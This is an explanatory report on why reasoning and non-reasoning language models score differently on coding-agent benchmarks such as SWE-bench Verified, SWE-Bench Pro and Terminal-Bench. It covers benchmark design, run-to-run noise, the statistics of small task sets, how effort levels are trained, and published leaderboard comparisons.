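# Reasoning and non-reasoning models on coding-agent benchmarks: why their scores differ and what the evidence shows

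## What is compared and how a coding agent gets its score

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository by itself, searching files, editing them and running tests until it decides the job is finished. Companies and independent testers measure these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks, and publish the share of tasks each agent completes. Some of the models are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer or act. Non-reasoning models, also called chat models, answer or act without that separate phase. The two kinds often score differently on the same benchmark, and people usually attribute the difference to the reasoning.

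A gap between two scores is weak evidence for that explanation, though the explanation is plausible. People use "reasoning against non-reasoning" for three comparisons that differ in how much else they hold constant. A coding agent's score also varies by several points between runs with an identical setup.

### Three comparisons under one name

Readers of leaderboards mostly compare a reasoning model with a separately trained non-reasoning model. This comparison can show which model solves more tasks, but not how much of the difference comes from reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training data and how much their developers trained them on agent tasks.

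Further training on coding-agent work can raise a model's score considerably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B and a version of it that other researchers had trained further on such work. Both ran in the same harness, the program around a model that supplies its prompt, tools and limits and keeps the history of the conversation. Over ten runs each, the original solved 23.9% of tasks on average and the further-trained version 34.4%. That version had been trained in the same harness, which will have helped. A ten-point gap between a reasoning model and a chat model could come entirely from such training.

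Many current models can run with thinking on or off, meaning with or without a separate reasoning phase. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in size, training data or general knowledge cannot explain a gap in their scores. The comparison still only approximates the effect of reasoning, because a model with thinking off can reason in the visible text between its actions or compensate by taking more actions. Its developers may also have put less work into that mode. The comparison therefore measures what a given model loses without its reasoning phase, but doesn't show how well a chat model designed to work without one would do.

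The effort level is a provider's setting that controls how much a model reasons and works, with names such as none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied it in eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. An experiment like this can show whether more reasoning keeps increasing the number of solved tasks or stops helping at some point, which a comparison of reasoning on and off cannot.

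Comparing effort levels has its own problems. Level names do not match across providers: GLM-5.2 offers only none, high and max, so its "high" is its lowest reasoning level, and Kimi K3 has no "none" at all. Providers also train their levels in different ways. The setting affects how much the model plans and how many tools it calls, as well as how long it reasons, so a comparison of effort levels is a comparison of whole working styles. Comparing "none" with any other level can also mean comparing thinking off with thinking on, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5 in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

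### One run, from issue to verdict

Django, a web framework written in Python, has a Paginator class that splits a long list of items into pages. A user filed an issue asking for a way to loop over a Paginator directly and get its pages one by one, and the maintainers added the feature. The issue later became a benchmark task, and Bjarnason and colleagues describe what Qwen3-32B did with it.

The agent starts with the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The harness presents these to the agent in a prompt. In the set-up used by the research group Epoch AI, described on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the prompt names the repository, lists the tools, gives the limit on tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes an instruction not to change the tests. The agent works in a container with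 no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the repository's later history from it because that history contains the human fix.

Qwen3-32B first generated reasoning tokens, the text of its reasoning phase. Commercial providers bill for these and often hide them from the user, but with an open model anyone can read them. The reasoning text restated the request, described the current approach as relying on an attribute called page_range, and gave the next step as finding where the class was defined. The model then issued a shell command to search django/core/. The harness ran the command, added the output to the conversation and called the model again.

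Each such call to the model is called a step and usually ends in one action. The full record of steps and replies is called the trajectory. The harness resends the conversation so far at every step, so later steps cost more than early ones, and what the model read or wrote at the start continues to influence its actions.

In this run, the wide search led the model to read the surrounding code with some care and add the new method in the right place. An agent then typically runs the repository's existing tests, or a small script that reproduces the reported problem, and goes back to editing if something breaks. Runs vary widely in length. Sun and colleagues counted an average of 14.7 calls for GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, on the tasks from a harder benchmark that it solved at every effort level. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of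 104 steps in one harness and 141 in another on 45 difficult tasks.

A run ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. Epoch AI allows two million tokens of fresh input and output, then requires the model to submit whatever it has. Sun and colleagues allowed 250 calls on one benchmark and, following that benchmark's rule, counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure even if the code was right. Rules like these affect a model that reasons at length differently from one that does not.

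After the agent finishes, the benchmark's own program tests the changed repository with two groups of tests, which the agent never saw. One group failed before the fix and should now pass. The other passed before and should still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agent's solve rate is the share of tasks it solves.

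A coding agent gets no partial credit and no credit for style, so reasoning can raise its solve rate only by turning final code that would have failed into code that passes. Reaching the same fix in half the steps, or writing a fix that is easier to read, doesn't change the score.

### The benchmarks and where they stand

The Django task comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this collection in August 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older set called SWE-bench, with three engineers per problem, and keeping 500. The 500 come from twelve open-source Python projects, nearly half of them from Django. The reviewers also estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knew the code: under 15 minutes for 194 tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 261, one to four hours for 42, and more than four hours for three. Brand and Denain report that the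 human fixes changed an average of 5 lines in the easiest group, 14 in the next, and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group.

About nine tenths of the benchmark's 500 tasks are rated at less than an hour of work. If long reasoning helps mainly on hard problems, an average over all the tasks will hide most of the benefit. Liu and Han separate out the 45 tasks rated at an hour or more because they expected differences between harnesses to matter most there.

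The best models also now solve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. As of September 2026, the testing firm Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and six more models at 95% or above on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and it has stopped running new models on the benchmark. Liu and Han got somewhat lower figures with Claude Opus 5.5 when they cut off its network access. In one harness, it solved 422 of 447 easier tasks and 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest, about 93% overall, which leaves some room for improvement on the hardest tasks but very little on the rest.

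What remains is partly noise in the tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10% the year before. OpenAI described such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as they stand. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass most of the faulty ones, and an obvious possible explanation is familiarity with the published answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

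It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI built this set, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public, according to Scale Labs, the company's research arm. The tasks are marked the same way but are larger, and the public ones cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When Scale AI introduced the set in *SWE-Bench Pro*, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks, while leading models at the time scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

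Eight months later the best score was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Sun and colleagues used a sample of 44 tasks, four from each of the 11 public repositories, which is important to the evidence on effort levels.

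Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks rather than repository repair. The tasks range from system administration to training a model, and each has its own checking program. In one task in the current version, the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The checker compares the replacement's results with the original's and requires the replacement to run at least 5,000 times faster.

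Terminal-Bench scores depend on which version was used. Sun and colleagues used version 2.1, which has 89 tasks and which the Terminal-Bench team (2026) released in May 2026 after repairing 28 of them. By the time of version 3.0, the leading models all had similar, high scores on 2.1. The team reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on 2.1 and 33.8% on the 74 harder tasks of 3.0. For version 4.0, the team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit, so earlier results are not comparable. The best score on its 66 tasks in late 2026 is 67.2%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis on its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra is equivalent to about two tasks.

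The newest of the four, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It grades an agent's change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for repositories they maintain. Some criteria are blocking, and a change that misses one of them gets zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted sum over the criteria, so it is not strictly a solve rate. Many criteria reward thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code that the request did not mention. All 132 tasks are private.

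FrontierCode is far from saturated. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Cognition reports each model's score at the effort level where it did best. This is a fair way to show what a model can do, but because scores are noisy, the highest of several is on average a little too high, and this bias tends to be larger for models with more effort levels.

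### How much of a gap is chance

Bjarnason and colleagues gave the same model the Django task a second time, in the same harness, with the temperature at zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from the choice of each token. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical, but they differed at the 94th. In the run described above, the model turned to checking the Django source code in general and searched the whole directory. In the other, it set out to search for the class by name and looked only in one file, which it had guessed correctly. It then put the new method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed.

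Setting the temperature to zero does not make a run repeatable in practice, because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it batches the work. One different token can change the agent's next command and therefore what the model reads next, so the runs diverge.

These accidents only partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, over all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each set of ten, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two single runs of the same agent will differ by no more than about 4 points 95% of the time. Their further-trained Qwen model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. For more than a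 third of the tasks, whether an attempt succeeded depended on chance.

More runs help detect smaller gains. With that typical deviation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true gain of 2 points 80% of the time takes nine runs of each agent. A gain of 1 point takes 36 runs, and a gain of 5 points takes two.

Small sets of tasks add a second kind of chance, since a different draw of tasks would have given a different score. Suppose an agent solves 55% of 44 tasks, which is about where many models land on the SWE-Bench Pro sample of Sun and colleagues. The standard error of that score is

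√(0.55 × 0.45 / 44) = 0.075,

or 7.5 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 15 points either way. Sun and colleagues, with a slightly better formula, give an interval of 40% to 68% for a model that solved 24 of the 44.

If two agents have scores like this and the scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is √2 times as large, about 21 points, because the squares of independent errors add. One agent would have to solve nine more tasks than the other before the gap could be distinguished from chance.

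But the scores are not unrelated if both agents worked on the same 44 tasks. Some tasks are easy and both solve them, others are hard and neither does, and these say nothing about which agent is better. Only the disagreements carry information. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first agent solved and c the number that only the second solved, out of n tasks. The difference in solve rate is (b − c)/n, and if the agents are really equal its standard error is roughly

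√(b + c) / n.

Two agents with unrelated results would disagree on about 22 of the 44 tasks, for which the formula gives the margin of 21 points. Real agents disagree much less. Liu and Han found that rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the verdict on a median of 13% of their 45 hard tasks. At that rate, two runs would disagree on about six of 44 tasks, and the margin would fall to about 11 points. Switching to another model changed 26% of verdicts, which puts the margin at about 15 points. If switching modes changes fewer verdicts than switching models, then, other things being equal, two modes of one model are easier to tell apart on a small benchmark than two separate models.

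The usual test for such data, McNemar's exact test, treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one between b and c. Six disagreements give a significant result at the customary 5% threshold only if all six favour the same agent, in which case the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Five disagreements are too few, because the probability is about 6% even if all five favour the same agent.

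Liu and Han expressed this as statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real difference. With 45 tasks, a true gap of about a dozen points is statistically significant only about half the time, and no gap of any size is detected 80% of the time. With 445 tasks, a gap of about 5 points is detected 80% of the time. These figures assume the rate of disagreement they saw between harnesses, and comparisons with more disagreement will have less power.

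A statistically significant difference between scores may disappear when the test is repeated, so even significant results should be checked with a second run. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses on the larger set. In the first run, all three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, a significant difference even after correction for the number of comparisons. Averaged over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

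Most experiments on reasoning have run each task only once. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per effort level because testing eight models at up to five levels each already cost thousands of dollars. If changing the effort level alters no more pass-or-fail results than a rerun does, the margin of error on the difference between two levels is about 11 points on their 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 7 or 8 points on the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

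## How extra reasoning could help or hurt a multi-step code change

An experiment with a margin of error of 7 to 11 points can easily miss a real effect, so it helps to estimate the likely size of the effect beforehand. The size depends largely on how much the agent can find out by running commands instead of reasoning.

### What writing things down adds

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, passes each token through 61 layers before it has to produce an output, according to its developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some problems need more consecutive steps than one pass allows. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back as input. Hashim compares this to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned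 about it?* (2026).

Suppose an issue asks for a function to take a new argument, and four other files call that function. A model that first lists the callers and works out what each should pass is less likely to leave one of them broken. Reasoning can also help to find the cause of a bug. An error message usually names the line where the program crashed, but the wrong value may have come from somewhere else, and the model has to trace it back through several functions. Before submitting, the model can check its patch against the issue and find, say, that the new code fails on an empty list. Anthropic similarly says that at a lower effort setting, a Claude model keeps its abilities but spends less time planning, exploring options, re-reading and verifying.

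Reasoning cannot supply facts from parts of the repository that the model has not read, such as the name of a helper function in an unopened file. It also could not have reliably produced the name get_annotation, which a hidden test in SWE-bench Verified requires but the task description does not mention.

### How it can lower a score

Extra reasoning can hurt when it leads an agent to guess at something it could have quickly tested. For example, an agent may need to know whether a function accepts an empty string. A one-line command would settle this in a second, while reasoning from the function's name and from similar libraries might give the right answer nine times in ten. A wrong guess stays in the conversation history and affects later steps. Researchers have looked in agents' records for this habit of reasoning instead of testing, which they call overthinking.

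Reasoning also takes up room. An agent that writes 2,000 reasoning tokens at each of 100 steps adds 200,000 tokens to its history if the harness keeps them. That is about two fifths of the 512,000 tokens that DeepSeek allowed in its own coding-agent tests. Resending the history at every step makes total token use grow with the square of the number of steps, as Epoch AI points out. If commands and their output add 2,000 tokens per step, then over 100 steps the model rereads

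2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 9.9 million tokens.

Another 2,000 reasoning tokens per step would double this to 19.8 million. Epoch AI allows 20 million tokens of cached (previously processed) input on SWE-bench Verified, which it considers a high limit.

A harness can free up space in the context window by dropping old reasoning, but the model may then have to repeat some of that work. With DeepSeek's V3.2, earlier reasoning was dropped whenever a new user message arrived. V4 keeps all of it in conversations that use tools.

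Extra reasoning can also make a run exceed its time limit. At 100 tokens per second, those 200,000 reasoning tokens take 33 minutes to generate. In Epoch AI's published results for DeepSWE, another benchmark of repository tasks, a run that times out or overflows the context window counts as a failure. The short agent program published by SWE-bench (2025) can stop a run at a maximum number of calls or a maximum cost. A model that reasons at length before each command has an advantage under a cap on calls but a disadvantage under a cap on cost.

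### Five decisions and a test suite

Suppose a code change needs five decisions, and the final code passes only if all five are right. Say a model gets each decision right 85% of the time without reasoning and 90% of the time with it. If the decisions are independent, reasoning raises the solve rate from 44% (0.85⁵) to 59% (0.90⁵), so a 5-point gain on each decision becomes a 15-point gain on the whole task.

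Now let the agent run tests. Suppose they expose a share r of the wrong decisions, and the agent repairs every one they expose. If p is the chance of getting a decision right at first and n the number of decisions, the solve rate becomes

[1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)]ⁿ.

The table gives the solve rate without and with reasoning for changes that need five and twenty decisions.

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Five decisions | Twenty decisions |
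|---|---|---|
| None | 44% → 59% | 4% → 12% |
| Half | 68% → 77% | 21% → 36% |
| 80% | 86% → 90% | 54% → 67% |

On the five-decision change, reasoning adds 15 points without feedback, but only about 10 if tests catch half the errors and less than 5 if they catch 80%, because the tests would have caught many of the errors that reasoning prevents. Results from single-call tasks, which a model answers in one response with no tools or feedback, may therefore exaggerate how much reasoning helps an agent. An experiment with 44 tasks and a margin of 11 points would usually miss a gain of less than 5 points.

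On the twenty-decision change, feedback instead increases the gain from reasoning, from 8 points to between 12 and 15. Without feedback, the model rarely solves the task in either mode. Feedback raises the solve rate to the middle of the range, where a small improvement in each decision makes the most difference. So feedback should make the benefit of reasoning harder to detect on short tasks, which make up most of SWE-bench Verified, and may make it easier to detect on long ones.

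These figures depend on assumptions that often fail in real repositories, including that the five decisions are independent. If a single misreading of the issue makes all five wrong together, the solve rate without tests rises from 85% to 90%, a gain of 5 points instead of 15.

The model also assumes that reasoning reduces the errors tests catch and the errors they miss by the same proportion. In the case where 15% of decisions go wrong and tests catch half of those errors, reasoning prevents a third of all errors, or 5 percentage points. If the tests would have caught all the prevented errors, the gain is zero. If the tests would have missed them all, the remaining error rate falls from 7.5% to 2.5% per decision and the solve rate rises from 68% to 88%. This 20-point gain is larger than the gain without any tests. A repository's existing tests mostly predate the request for the change, so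 they tend to miss misunderstandings of the request.

Reasoning may also change r. A model that reasons more may write better tests, which would increase the gain from reasoning. If it skips tests instead, and the share of errors caught drops from 50% to 25%, the remaining error rate is 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% per decision. The rate without reasoning was the same (0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5%), so making fewer initial errors would bring no net benefit. Repairs also use up steps and sometimes fail, and agents' own checks can miss errors that the benchmark's tests catch.

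### Reasoning with thinking off

A model with thinking off can still write an analysis in the visible text before each command. The harness keeps this text in the history, so a plan written there remains available at every later step.

Without reasoning, the model can also spread the work over more steps. An agent that reads a file, tries an edit and checks the result is working through the problem in stages, using the result of each step in place of written reasoning. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning set to none and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much, mainly because of the input tokens.

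A model can also do some of its reasoning within the computation for each token, without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better after pretraining (those with lower perplexity) reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability.

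If a stronger base model can do more without written reasoning, the gap between scores with thinking on and off should narrow on any fixed set of tasks as models improve. A small gap would then show that written reasoning adds little to what the model can already do without it, though the tasks might still require reasoning.

### How developers make effort levels

Developers teach models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the recipe that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. The model attempts a maths or programming problem, a checker or a set of tests scores the answer 1 or 0, and training makes outputs like those that scored 1 more likely. DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and its format, not the reasoning text, yet the model learned to write out intermediate explanations, backtrack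 and correct itself.

When a model is trained on repository tasks and its output is a whole trajectory, the same reward also reinforces good searches, edits and test runs. This is one way a reasoning model can differ from a chat model in more than its reasoning.

Developers add effort levels on top of this training in different ways, several of which Sun and colleagues summarise. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Qwen3 uses a thinking budget, an upper limit on reasoning tokens, and the software interrupts the reasoning when the model reaches it. A budget has no effect on a task that needs little reasoning, but it can force the model to act on a half-finished analysis of a hard one. In the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested, which did not include Qwen3, effort behaved more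 like a multiplier on all computation than like a cap.

DeepSeek-V4 has three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for each mode, using different context windows and length penalties (deductions from the reward for long output). It then merged the specialists, more than ten in all, into one model by on-policy distillation. In this process, the final model generates its own trajectories, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists. Think Max also gets an extra instruction at the start of the system prompt, which sets the effort to "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". Comparing Think High with Think Max therefore partly compares their prompts.

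The merging complicates comparisons of thinking on and off, because the weights that produce DeepSeek-V4's answers in Non-think mode also learned from specialists that reasoned at length. If some of that skill carries over, Non-think mode still benefits from reasoning done during training. An on/off experiment would then measure the value of reasoning during the task but underestimate its total value.

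According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a separate expert for each combination of subject area and effort level, then merged the experts by distillation. Moonshot's training penalized only trajectories that exceeded a token budget set for each problem. In agent tasks, the budget covers tool-call text as well as reasoning, so a model can exceed it by writing long commands. Thinking Machines Lab used a continuous effort value for its model Inkling, with a penalty for each token.

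### What SWE-2's reward implies

Cognition trained its coding model SWE-2 from Kimi K3 and released it in September 2026. It trained all of SWE-2's effort levels in one run of reinforcement learning with the reward

R = S − λₑC.

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ is a penalty that differs by effort level. This simple formula shows what a developer asks for when it trains a model to work at "medium" or "max" effort.

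For an attempt with success probability p and average cost c, the expected reward is p − λₑc. An extra action that costs d and raises the success probability by Δ increases the expected reward only if

Δ > λₑd.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 0.30 per dollar at medium effort and 0.05 at max. The agent has a patch that is 90% likely to be right. Writing and running one more test would cost $0.20 and expose 30% of wrong patches, which the agent would then repair. The test would therefore raise the chance of success by 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percentage points. At medium effort, the penalty for the test is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 points, so the agent should submit the patch without the test. At max, the penalty is only 1 point, so the agent should run the test.

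If each further test works equally well, an agent at medium effort should continue testing until its patch is 80% likely to be right, since 0.20 × 0.30 is 6 points. At max effort, it should continue until about 97%. On a trivial task, where the first patch is 99% likely to be right, both levels should submit immediately. Under this reward, high effort should therefore lead to more work only where that work is likely to help. A model has to estimate its own chance of success to behave this way, and the multiplier that Sun and colleagues observed suggests that models do this badly.

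The formula treats reasoning like any other work. If a thousand reasoning tokens and a test run cost the same, each must raise the chance of success by the same amount to be worth it. Training with this reward should therefore change the number of steps as well as the length of the reasoning, and it did. Cognition reports that SWE-2 averaged 53 steps at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max on an earlier version of FrontierCode. Anthropic's *Claude Code effort level and model selection* likewise lists the number of steps among what effort controls. When a higher effort level scores better, the extra points may come from the additional steps rather than longer reasoning.

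Cognition chose each penalty to match the slope of Kimi K3's curve of performance against cost. If a level is at a point where another dollar buys 4 more points, a penalty of 0.04 per dollar cancels that gain, so the model can't earn more reward by spending slightly more or less. To earn more, it has to solve more tasks for the same money, or the same number for less. A much larger penalty would push the level towards cheap, quick attempts, and a much smaller one would push it towards expensive ones.

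If training worked perfectly, higher effort would never be worse on average. Let medium effort have success rate p₁ and cost c₁, and let max have p₂ and c₂, with penalties λ₁ > λ₂. Each level does at least as well under its own penalty as it would by copying the other:

p₁ − λ₁c₁ ≥ p₂ − λ₁c₂

p₂ − λ₂c₂ ≥ p₁ − λ₂c₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₁ − λ₂)(c₂ − c₁) ≥ 0, so max costs at least as much as medium. The second line then gives p₂ ≥ p₁ + λ₂(c₂ − c₁), so max also succeeds at least as often.

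This holds for the average over the training tasks, but max effort can still do worse on individual tasks. Suppose the model learns to tidy up neighbouring code at max effort, which raises the success rate by 10 points on 90% of tasks and lowers it by 20 points on the other 10%, where it breaks something. The average gain is 7 points, so training will reinforce the habit if the penalty for the extra tokens is small enough, and max effort will then be worse on 10% of tasks. Max effort can also do worse because real training falls short of the best possible behaviour and benchmark tasks differ from training tasks. Sun and colleagues likewise note that length-based rewards in general don't guarantee a better result at a higher setting on every task.

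Even when higher effort makes a model more likely to solve a task, a single pair of runs can show the reverse. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at medium effort and 85% at max, and the runs are independent, medium will succeed and max will fail in 12% of pairs (0.80 × 0.15), while the opposite will happen in 17%.

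## Leaderboard comparisons of separate reasoning and chat models

At first, developers sold reasoning models and chat models as separate products, so the early evidence on reasoning in coding agents came from tables that listed the two side by side. DeepSeek released its chat model V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. Guo, Yang and colleagues reported SWE-bench Verified scores for both, and for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compared a new chat model with the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In August, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and DeepSeek published scores for its new model V3.1 alongside those of its older models. Ma, Li and colleagues ran several of the same models in a harness built at Alibaba for *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025).

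The table gives their solve rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the effort level in brackets where the source states one.

| Date | Run by | Harness | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Guo and colleagues | Agentless | R1 49.2%, o1 48.9% (OpenAI's figure) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50.8%, V3 42.0% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own | o3-mini (high) 49.3%, o1 (high) 41.0% | GPT-4.1 54.6% |
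| August 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own | GPT-5 (high) 74.9%, o3 (high) 69.1% | GPT-4.1 54.6% |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own | R1-0528 44.6% | V3-0324 45.4% |
| 2025 | Ma and colleagues | SWE-SynInfer+ | o1 45.6%, R1 41.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.2%, V3 39.0% |

### No consistent winner

In DeepSeek's January 2025 comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, had the best score at repairing repositories. Its lead over R1 was 1.6 points, well within what chance can produce between two runs, so the result is best treated as a tie. R1 was much better at contest problems, but that advantage did not carry over to repairing repositories. On Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, Guo and colleagues estimated a rating of 2029 for R1, better than 96% of human competitors, and 717 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, better than about 20%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for school students,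 R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and Claude 16.0%.

GPT-4.1 was a stronger example because it seemed to beat OpenAI's own reasoning models. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, drew attention to its score "without being a reasoning model" in a post quoted in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*. Here too the order reversed on mathematics, with GPT-4.1 scoring 48.1% on AIME 2024, o1 74.3% and o3-mini 87.3%. Both reasoning models were also well ahead on Aider's polyglot benchmark, a set of short programming exercises with one retry.

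GPT-4.1's lead over o1 looks solid. OpenAI left out 23 tasks that would not run on its systems, but if they all counted as failures, GPT-4.1 would still score 52.1%, above every published score for o1 (41.0%, 45.6% and 48.9%). Part of o1's weakness may come from how it used tools rather than how it reasoned. GPT-4.1's lead over o3-mini is doubtful. Ma and colleagues list o3-mini at 40% in Agentless and at 61% with OpenAI's tools, so changing the harness is enough to move it from behind GPT-4.1 to ahead of it.

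By August 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by 14.5 and 20.3 points, far more than chance could explain. But OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on real-world coding tasks with the help of start-ups, and tuned it for products such as Cursor and its own Codex. OpenAI also prompted GPT-5 to verify solutions thoroughly, an instruction that had not helped o3. GPT-5's 20-point lead therefore includes the effect of at least one more generation of training for agent work.

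That month the SWE-bench team compared GPT-5 with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, using mini-SWE-agent, the team's short harness whose only tool is a command line. GPT-5 at medium effort scored about the same as Sonnet 4, and Claude Opus 4 scored higher than both. Sonnet 4 can run with or without a reasoning phase. The team doesn't say which it used, but its configuration file for Sonnet 4 sets the temperature to zero and contains no thinking option, so thinking was very probably off.

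Sonnet 4 still wrote out some reasoning in that test with thinking off, because every model was prompted to write a section headed THOUGHT before each command. Sonnet 4 also took more steps than GPT-5. GPT-5 gained little after about 30 steps, while Sonnet 4 kept solving tasks until about 100. GPT-5.6 Luna likewise took more steps with reasoning set to none.

In August 2025, GPT-5 was either 20 points ahead or level, depending on the chat model it was compared with, so a single pair of models can't represent reasoning and chat models in general.

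### Two differences in one gap

When a leaderboard compares a reasoning model with a chat model, the models differ in both how their developers trained them and how much they reason during the task. Two kinds of training and two levels of reasoning give four possible combinations.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat training | *a*: a chat model as sold, such as V3 | *b*: the same chat model, prompted to write a long analysis before it acts |
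| Reasoning training | *c*: a reasoning model with its reasoning phase switched off | *d*: a reasoning model as sold, such as R1 |

Let each letter also stand for the solve rate in its cell. A leaderboard shows *a* and *d*, and the gap between them has three parts:

d − a = (c − a) + (b − a) + (d − c − b + a).

The training effect, c − a, is what reasoning training adds when the model works without a reasoning phase. The thinking effect, b − a, is what long reasoning adds to a model without that training. The rest is the interaction, which is how much more the model gains from thinking after reasoning training. Some interaction is likely, because a chat model that hasn't been trained to reason at length may do it badly.

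Here are three invented cases in which a reasoning model beats a chat model by 65% to 50%.

| Invented case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Training | Thinking | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly training | 50 | 51 | 63 | 65 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly thinking | 50 | 60 | 52 | 65 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Mostly interaction | 50 | 51 | 51 | 65 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

The leaderboard looks identical in all three cases. A user who switched thinking off would lose only 2 points in the case where training accounts for most of the gap, and 13 or 14 in the others. An on/off test in one model measures d − c, so it can show whether the training effect dominates, but separating the effect of thinking from the interaction also requires *b*.

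On real leaderboards, the apparent training effect also includes the effects of differences in model size and pretraining. The columns are also not fully separate, because prompting a chat model to write out a thought before every command moves it part of the way from *a* to *b*.

### DeepSeek's models as a partial control

V3 and R1 make a better comparison than most pairs because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, V3-Base. Their size and pretraining are identical, so R1's 7.2-point lead over V3 in January 2025 must come from later training, thinking, or both.

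The chat model's lead was smaller in other harnesses. It shrank to 2.2 points in the test by Ma and colleagues. When DeepSeek ran updated versions of the two models in its own agent harness, V3-0324 led R1-0528 by 0.8 points. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. On an early version of Terminal-Bench, the chat model scored 13.3% and the reasoning model 5.7%.

R1 had done best in Agentless, which is barely an agent because the model doesn't have to decide which command to run next. According to SWE-bench, Agentless retrieves relevant code, has the model propose many one-shot edits and picks the best one. Guo and colleagues say that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and its training had not prepared it for a hundred steps at a command line. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a solve rate of 25.4% for the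 original R1, about half of DeepSeek's figure.

This pattern fits the earlier calculation in which reasoning helped more without feedback than with it, at least on short tasks. It fits a lack of tool training equally well, and the scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

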